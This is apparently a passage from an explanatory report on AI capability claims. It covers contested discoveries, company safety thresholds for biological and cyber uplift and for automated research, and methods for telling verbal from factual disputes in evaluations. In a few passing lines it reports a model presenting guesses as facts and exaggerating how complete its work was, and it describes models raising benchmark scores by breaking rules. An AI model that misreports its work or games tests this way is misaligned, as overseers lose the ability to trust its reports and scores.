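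The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. Adamczewski and Bloom think it was probably his oldest open problem before it was solved. The solution earns no credit in the official score because it cost $105 over the limit. That rule is reasonable for comparing models, but it isn't a good reason to leave the result out of a history of mathematics.

A problem's importance is partly a matter of opinion. Bloom calls his selection very personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, sets in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. He had earlier criticised the use of his full website as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved there were obscure and could be solved with small variations on familiar methods. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of open problems, sorted into tiers of significance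 with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians.

A model may fail the benchmark even though it can find a mathematical argument, because it may be unable to write that argument in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the original proof could cite.

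The First Proof project avoids this burden by using human referees. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. In the second round, thirty referees judged 39 answers from four AI systems, and answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This tests whether a system can find an unpublished proof, though at least one person already knew each result.

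Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone with any budget, so the figure isn't a model's score. To avoid contamination from the published proofs, Epoch AI plans to compare future models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

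### The enzyme dispute

In biology, a search of the published literature can miss what other laboratories already know. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the model worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

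Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search public databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of the model examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy found a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then showed in laboratory experiments that the repeats give rise to distinct short RNAs.

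Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Goel notes that the enzyme itself was already known. The claim that the system is new rests on the repeats and a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed for a patent covering them in 2023. He says his group identified the associated repeats and protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for writing and coding, and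 Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. Reporters examined messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre's account and Anthropic's first point can both be true, because specialists may know of a result that has not been published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, told the reporters that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. If a public version of the patent filing described the repeats as well as the enzymes, the system would already have been in the published record.

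Mestre also doubted that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, particularly since its RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences. But speed alone is weak evidence of a leak, because 950 agents working for the full 21 hours would have done about 20,000 hours of work. Mestre accepts that coincidences happen, but he was also struck that Claude had used the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed. That experiment had recorded the RNA of viruses of the right type, so anyone studying the system would have had good reason to look at it.

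By October his view was more specific. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and that he thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

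Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's position that its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the experiments. Those instructions could still have mattered a great deal, because they included five example enzymes. If all five were close relatives of the ART enzyme, they would have pointed towards the answer, whereas varied examples would have left a very broad search. The researchers haven't published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six people who wrote the research paper are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise makes the wording of the prompts more important, though it doesn't show that any of them knew of the system.

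Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' full records, and by letting an outside group search the training data for Mestre's drafts. Someone could also repeat the search with another company's model, which would not have had access to his conversations with Claude. If that model found the repeats from the same instructions, the discovery could be explained without a leak. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the other model might be worse at the task.

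The system's importance would still be uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but suggested it might offer a new way to edit genes. He also acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the repeats intriguing enough to deserve further study. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or show in detail how the system works. Nobody yet knows what the system does for the virus, and finding out will take slower laboratory experiments.

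## How company safety thresholds define novel threats, uplift and automated research

When a company claims a scientific discovery, "novel" means new to the field, but in its safety policy the word describes threats that are new compared with existing dangers. These policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability that the company says will trigger added safeguards. Rewording a threshold can therefore change what a company has to do about a model, even if the model's test results stay the same.

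### Known and novel threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance, it said the April 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

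OpenAI tracks a risk this closely only if it passes five tests, one of which is that the harm must be "net new". A harm is net new if the same people could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Harm from a known weapon can therefore count, for example if a model let a novice do what previously took a trained specialist.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has separate thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

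| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Novel threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: can stand in for the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |

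OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known threats are similar, but their thresholds for novel threats differ more, because OpenAI's covers help to an expert, while Anthropic's covers help to a team that lacks one. A model that greatly helped a leading specialist but couldn't replace one might reach OpenAI's Critical level without crossing Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A model could also reach Critical without any novel threat, by automating work on a threat that regulators already list.

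OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has two routes. A model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy given only a general goal. The first route requires new flaws but not new methods. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model, and in September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much easier standard to meet than showing that a model has it, so a company that acts on the easier standard will add safeguards sooner.

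Other companies set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its "critical capability levels" for the threats that need the strictest handling, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

### How the wording of CB-2 changed

Anthropic has described the more serious biological threshold in three ways since 2025. A March 2025 version of its policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1) instead referred to "threat actors" and gave moderately resourced teams backed by experts as the example. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, introduced the idea of replacing rare expertise. Version 3.4, from July, has the current text.

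| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Stands in for one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists, from design to use |
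| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The meaning of "novel" changed too. In version 3.1, the word appears in the threshold's title but not in its description, which distinguishes weapons by how much damage they could do. The current description refers to "novel development" and identifies it by the scarce expertise it requires. A weapon could be novel in one of these senses but not the other.

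Some of the changes make the threshold harder to cross and others make it easier. Replacing a world-leading specialist is a much higher standard than giving significant help. But the required harm is now smaller, and a team with more money should need less help from the model. A model that gave an expert team significant help towards something far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace a specialist, would cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace a specialist, but only for work on a threat comparable to COVID-19, would cross only the new one.

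### Whether the change alters verdicts

Anthropic writes in its log that version 3.3 "revises our threshold" to follow the threat of concern more closely. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.8, it instead calls the change a clarification of what the earlier threshold meant. Anthropic adds in the same passage, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that its past arguments for why a model didn't cross the old threshold would also show that it didn't cross the new one.

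That is a reasonable claim about past models, because a model that can't give experts significant help can't replace a leading specialist either. But a model below the new threshold could still have been above the old one, and this is the case that matters as models improve.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the old wording to Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model could not yet provide uplift, meaning additional help, to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons. In June, two weeks after the wording changed, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it did not cross CB-2. The reason given in February could not have supported the June verdict. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold either, because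 significant help might still fall short of enabling anything far worse than COVID-19. But the new wording allows a verdict of "not crossed" where the old test, "significantly helps", was at least arguably met.

The decision on Mythos 5.1, released in September, raises the same question. Experts rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

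On this scale, the model is clearly below the current threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. The old wording would have left more room for argument, because a rating of 2 or 3 could reasonably count as significant help. The published ratings can't settle the matter, because they don't measure the possible harm against that of COVID-19.

Anthropic's reasons for its verdict also fit the new wording better than the old. Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the findings of papers and gave overconfident estimates. Users with enough expertise to challenge the model caught its errors more often than others did. These faults are a serious obstacle for a team that wants the model to replace an expert it lacks, but matter less to a team that already has experts, which was the example in the old definition.

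One exercise gave more mixed evidence on whether a model can substitute for expertise in biology. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Teams whose biologist specialised in a relevant field scored slightly higher than those with a generalist, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. The comparison is very rough because there were only five teams, and it tested ordinary specialists rather than world-leading ones. Still, the result suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise.

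Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but thought the evidence thin for such an important decision. The verdict depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model, because it limited the model to about $50 of computation, while the human participants' two or three hours of work would cost several hundred dollars. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks. Anthropic holds the verdict "with some uncertainty", partly because the experts tested an earlier version of the model that may have had worse faults than the final one.

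The CB-2 verdict changes less in practice than its wording suggests. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to harm and advise policymakers about them. It had already extended the protections for Mythos 5.1 as a precaution. The policy's industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. They call for a strong argument that even well-resourced groups couldn't misuse or steal the model, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if its competitors don't.

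Anthropic is similarly cautious about CB-1. The system card's summary says that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, while the detailed sections say that it "may" cross the threshold and that Anthropic has treated earlier models as if they had crossed it. Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic sees less need to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The CB-1 label is therefore not a measurement of what the model can do.

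### Uplift compared with what

Both thresholds for known threats depend on uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than with a stated alternative. As a ratio,

uplift = success rate with the AI system / success rate with the alternative

OpenAI measures a model's uplift against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2 but gives no date for CB-1. Researchers who run trials usually give the control group access to today's internet. Companies also compare a new model with the models that competitors already offer. The figures in this table are invented and assume that 6% of novices succeed at some task with a new model.

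| Alternative | Success with the alternative | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 3 times |
| Today's internet, without AI | 3% | 2 times |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 4% | 1.5 times |
| A competitor's current model | 6% | None |

All four results are correct, and a company could call the model a large step or no step at all.

Comparison with a fixed date shows how small increases add up. If ten successive models each raised the success rate by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise it about sixfold. Comparison with the latest alternative would miss this total increase. Anthropic partly guards against the problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part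 in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

A fixed date makes the experiment impossible to run, because testers can't give people the internet of 2021. Some of the improvement since then also comes from things other than AI, such as newly published methods. Testers can run a trial against today's internet, which shows what access to a model adds now. But the result isn't equivalent to OpenAI's comparison, and it will understate uplift as OpenAI defines it if today's internet is more helpful than the tools of 2021.

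### A laboratory trial and a written test

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

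Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. Even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which gave them many more successes to analyse. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Fewer people in the AI group finished everything, but the pooled estimate measures success on individual tasks rather than completion of them all. The interval includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn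 most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

Models look far more capable on written tests. On a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who took it averaged 0.221. Anthropic considers any score at or above the experts' average notable, and treats such a score as one reason to think the model may have crossed CB-1.

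The test shows that the model can answer difficult questions that someone else has written. To benefit, a novice has to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong and do the physical work, and the trial measured all of this together. A model can therefore score highly on the test and still give novices little measurable uplift. If novices mainly lack manual skill, a model that knows more may help little, but if they mainly struggle to ask good questions, a model that takes more initiative could help a good deal.

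Neither result shows whether today's models cross the threshold. The trial used models from mid-2025, much weaker than those of late 2026, and its participants were ordinary volunteers, not people with a strong motive and months to practise. In the safety evaluators' terms, it measured what novices got out of the models, which may be less than the models could give. A repeat with current models and several hundred participants would be much more informative, particularly if it recorded where people got stuck.

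### What counts as automated research

The thresholds for automated AI research also depend on comparisons, but here the main question is what to compare. A company could measure how much of the work AI does, how well it replaces researchers or how fast the field advances. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced large advances in automating research, but Anthropic concluded that its model was below the threshold.

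| Measure | What it requires | Result announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of work | Claude "leads" the work, under human supervision | 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic: replacement threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Not crossed |
| Anthropic: acceleration threshold | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Not crossed |
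| OpenAI: "automated research intern" | A system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Anthropic's 26% doesn't contradict its other two results. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, and that the rest took as long as before and had to be done separately. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

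Research would go about a third faster, well short of double. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own work takes time and people have to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

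Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold. Anthropic defines twice the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so the threshold would require a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Researchers who wrote twice as much code might not come close to that if they were short of computing power or good ideas.

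Anthropic has also changed this definition, and the change can alter the verdict. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that the company observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year on some index, would have slowed to 5 without AI, and has stayed at 10 because of AI. AI has then doubled the pace under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4, which would require 20 points a year.

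Anthropic says it changed the text because people had asked about this situation. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives little reason to expect. This argument is good if the concern is how fast new dangers will appear, but less convincing if the concern is how much a company already relies on AI for research, because AI accounts for half of all progress in the example.

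The evidence for the September verdict is mostly internal. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work and found it far from able to replace them, especially the senior ones. It often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the model was above the long-term trend but roughly in line with other models since Claude Mythos Preview. The company no longer relies on automated research tasks for this decision, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It left many of its measures of acceleration out of the public version of its August risk report, so outsiders can't check the most direct evidence that the pace hasn't doubled. METR's external tests were consistent with the verdict, but Anthropic says it is less confident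 in its assessment than before and sees early signs of possible acceleration.

OpenAI's "intern" is a research goal, not a safety threshold. The Preparedness Framework sets the High level at an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A system can do an intern's tasks without having that much effect on every researcher's work. The definition of an intern also allows for supervision. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If success meant finishing without intervention, fewer than half of those tasks would count as successes.

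OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic's model would cross its acceleration threshold, but OpenAI's would fall short of the fivefold increase. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

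## How to test whether a disagreement is about words or facts

If automation tripled the pace of AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated research, because they define the threshold differently. If they disagreed about whether the pace had tripled, someone would have to measure it, because a clearer definition wouldn't help. Most disputes about AI capabilities involve both kinds of disagreement, and several methods can help separate them.

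### Banning the disputed word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. In his example, from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man "goes round" the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people see the distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

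Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and have both sides restate their disagreement without it. If they find a claim they still disagree about, and it was part of the original argument, at least some of the dispute is about facts. If they can't find one, the dispute is probably about words.

Suppose Maria says a model can reason and Tom says it can't. Each of them writes down what they believe about the model without using "reason" or close substitutes such as "think" and "understand".

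| Claim | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| It solves 90% of the problems as written | Yes | Yes |
| It solves 60% of them after someone rewords them | Yes | Yes |
| The score fell because the model had memorised the original problems | No | Yes |
| It would solve most problems that are twice as long | Yes | No |

If the list had only the first two claims, the dispute would be about the word "reason". Maria would be using it to mean solving most problems, and Tom would be using it to mean solving them however they are worded. But they also disagree about the last two claims, which they can test by giving the model new problems in the original style and then longer ones.

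Another pair of people could have the same argument while agreeing on all four claims, and then their dispute would be only about the word. Chalmers stresses that a sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. He also points out that people can have a verbal dispute without being able to define the word. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and a biologist could agree about every feature of the whale even if neither could define "fish" precisely. The method is therefore useful for a word like "reasoning", which people use confidently but struggle to define.

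People can also disagree about what the replacement words mean. Maria and Tom may find they disagree about whether a model has "memorised" a problem if it saw a close copy, and would then have to ban that word as well. They may also conclude too soon that they disagree only about words, and miss a factual disagreement. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a philosophy paper, warns that calling a debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that people who argued carefully were arguing about nothing.

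### When people still have to choose a meaning

Even a purely verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers gives the example of law, where deciding what counts as murder can change someone's life. Similarly, if an AI company's safety policy requires safeguards for models with "High" capability, two people who agree on every test result may still argue about what should count as High, because the answer determines whether the company must apply those safeguards.

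Banning the disputed word helps people argue directly about whether a company should release a model without extra safeguards if it doubles a novice's chance of success at a dangerous task. The method can't settle that question, because the answer depends on how much risk people are willing to accept and who would bear it.

A hospital and a software company could reasonably choose different models as the "best", because the ranking of models can change with the type of request. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this in 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. About 30% of the requests concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and people picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons even though the answers often barely differed.

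Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users give more weight to the requests that matter to them, and ten people tried it in a study. Such a tool makes the choice of meaning visible, but users could also adjust the weights until their favourite model came first. Narrow categories also contain few votes. With 53 models and 400 detailed topics, each model appears in only about 13 votes per topic on average, far too few for a reliable ranking.

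### Trying every defensible combination

People who disagree about how to score a test can find out whether their choices affect the conclusion by running a multiverse analysis, which means repeating the analysis under every defensible combination of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find reasonable alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for the rest.

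They tried this on a study that had found that news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. Six decisions, including which keywords to search for and which statistical model to use, gave 144 combinations. The estimated relationship was positive in all of them, so its direction didn't depend on these choices, but in some the uncertainty range included zero. A similar analysis did not support an earlier claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage.

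Suppose two AI models, A and B, each attempt the same set of tasks, with four attempts per task. Evaluators disagree about whether to use a plain harness or each company's own, whether a model must succeed in only one of its four attempts or in all of them, and whether to count a success achieved by breaking the rules. Each model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

| Harness | Successes required | Rule-breaking | Model A | Model B | Leader |
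|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Any of four | Failed | 70 | 62 | A |
| Plain | Any of four | Counted | 72 | 74 | B |
| Plain | All four | Failed | 40 | 45 | B |
| Plain | All four | Counted | 41 | 52 | B |
| Own | Any of four | Failed | 88 | 80 | A |
| Own | Any of four | Counted | 90 | 91 | B |
| Own | All four | Failed | 66 | 60 | A |
| Own | All four | Counted | 67 | 70 | B |

Model A leads in three of the eight combinations, none of which count rule-breaking. An evaluator can find out which choice matters most by changing one at a time. Changing the treatment of rule-breaking changes the leader in three of four comparisons. Changing the harness changes the leader in one of four, as does changing the number of successes required.

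How much a choice changes the scores doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. Counting rule-breaking affects the ranking most but raises scores by only about 6 points on average, compared with about 20 for using the companies' own harnesses and about 23 for accepting any success instead of requiring all four. Nearly all of the 6-point increase comes from Model B, which gains 10 points on average while Model A gains 1.5.

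The supporters of each model can now agree on the fact that Model B got more of its successes in these runs by breaking rules, and argue only about whether those successes should count. As with METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depends on whether someone wants to know what a model could do or whether it would do a job as instructed.

The fraction "three of eight" depends on which options the evaluators listed, so it doesn't mean that Model A has a 37.5% chance of being better. If they added a third harness that gave the same results as the companies' own, Model A would lead in five of twelve combinations, although nobody would have learned anything new about the models. Both models average 66.75 over the eight combinations, but that average doesn't correspond to any way a customer might use them.

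Some of the leads could also be due to chance. If the test had only 100 tasks, chance could easily explain even the largest gap, 11 points, assuming the two models' results are independent. With 1,000 tasks, all three of Model A's leads would be fairly clear, but only two of Model B's five would be.

Evaluators need separate runs for the two harnesses, but can apply all four scoring rules to the same runs. Other choices, such as the wording of a prompt, also need new runs, and testing every combination can quickly become too expensive. Linde and colleagues therefore suggest testing a small set of important combinations. They recommend publishing the list in advance, because researchers could otherwise choose combinations that favour the result they want.

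Real evaluations show similar reversals. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models under 26 configurations, which differed in details such as whether answer options had plain or bracketed letters. Four models came first at least once. One led in 16 configurations and another in 8, usually by wide margins. The model with 16 wins typically led by about 180 of the 3,679 questions, so most of its wins were not near-ties. A model that ranked eleventh under the reference configuration came close to first under a scoring rule that widely used evaluation software applies by default. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that comparisons between three models on safety and bias benchmarks can also reverse.

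### When the same judge gives different verdicts

A multiverse analysis can mislead if evaluators don't check how much the results vary when they rerun the same evaluation without changing anything. Yorke (2026) ran this check in *Behind Aggregate Scores* for Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges which of two other models gave the better answer.

Yorke used the same 500 requests and the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini throughout, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge's eight sets of instructions combined three choices, which were whether to use Arena-Hard's usual criteria or put accuracy first, whether to have the judge explain its reasoning or give only a verdict, and whether to tell it that the task was coding assistance. Yorke ran each set at least twice, at the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. In every run, the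 judge saw each pair of answers in both orders.

An overall score of 50 means the two models are level, and a higher score favours GPT-4.1 mini. Each request also results in a win for one model or a tie.

| Judge's instructions | Change in overall score | Requests with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, run again | About 1 point | 21.2% | None |
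| Coding description added | +0.5 points | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 points | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only | −4.1 points | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Running the same judge again changed about a fifth of the outcomes, but the overall score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs with the usual instructions, the outcome shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 requests and towards o3-mini on 49.

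The last column shows how much of each change reruns can't explain. For example, when the instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the usual instructions. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes under the usual instructions and 19.3% under the accuracy-first ones, an average of about 20.2%, which leaves 6.7 percentage points unexplained. Without the reruns, someone might have attributed the whole 26.9% to the new criteria, when about three-quarters of it was ordinary variation.

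Only 26.4% of the outcomes stayed the same across all 17 runs. If two teams disagree about which answer to a particular request is better, they may therefore mean the same thing by "better" but have each run an unreliable judge once. In that case, neither team has real evidence about the models.

The overall comparison did depend on whether the judge explained its reasoning. When it did, GPT-4.1 mini scored three to four points above 50 under all four sets of instructions. When it gave only a verdict, the two models were practically level under all four. Most of the outcomes that changed became ties, and the judge rarely switched from one winner to the other, so an evaluator who discards ties could miss much of the effect.

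The reliability needed depends on the use. A one-point variation may be acceptable for comparing two models, but three runs with no changes between them ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models because several had similar scores. Judgements on single requests need more care, especially if developers use them to train another model or to flag unsafe answers.

Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, which made changes of outcome more likely, so 21.2% is not typical of all comparisons. The study also has almost no independently checked answers, so it shows how often the judge's verdicts changed but not which verdicts were right.

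### Two tests of whether an ability is separate

Sometimes people use sound methods on the same data and still reach opposite conclusions. Zhu (2026) asked in *One Capability or Many?* whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work and tasks that require software tools, measure something that other benchmarks don't. The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

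The structural test used factor analysis, a method psychometricians use to infer hidden abilities from scores. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date could predict. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, their remaining scores should have formed their own factor. But the rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks.

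For the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions based on a single average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and predictions based on three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval excluded zero.

Restated without the phrase "separate ability", the two claims can both be true. The first is that the economic benchmarks don't vary together enough to form their own factor. The second is that several factors predict scores on those benchmarks better than one average does. Several factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better, so the second result shows that one average leaves out some useful information about benchmarks of all kinds, not that economic work is special.

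The predictive result also depends on the method. Several factors predicted better than the single average in linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but worse in tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups. Zhu relies on the linear methods because they made smaller errors overall. That is reasonable, but the analysis plan hadn't specified a method, so the evidence is weaker. Zhu also left out only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could still help predict it. Leaving out all four would better test whether ordinary benchmarks can replace them.

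### Writing down the definition first

An evaluator who chooses a definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Fixing the definition in advance prevents this. If the makers of models A and B had agreed beforehand to each use their own harness, require success in all four attempts and count rule-breaking as failure, Model A would have won by 66 to 60. Neither company could then have switched rules without everyone noticing.

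Zhu's study shows that committing to a test in advance is both valuable and awkward. One prediction was that removing the effect of release date would reduce the strongest factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. Counting each model once, instead of once for every setting, would have produced a drop of 24.1 points and met the threshold, but the plan had made that a secondary check.

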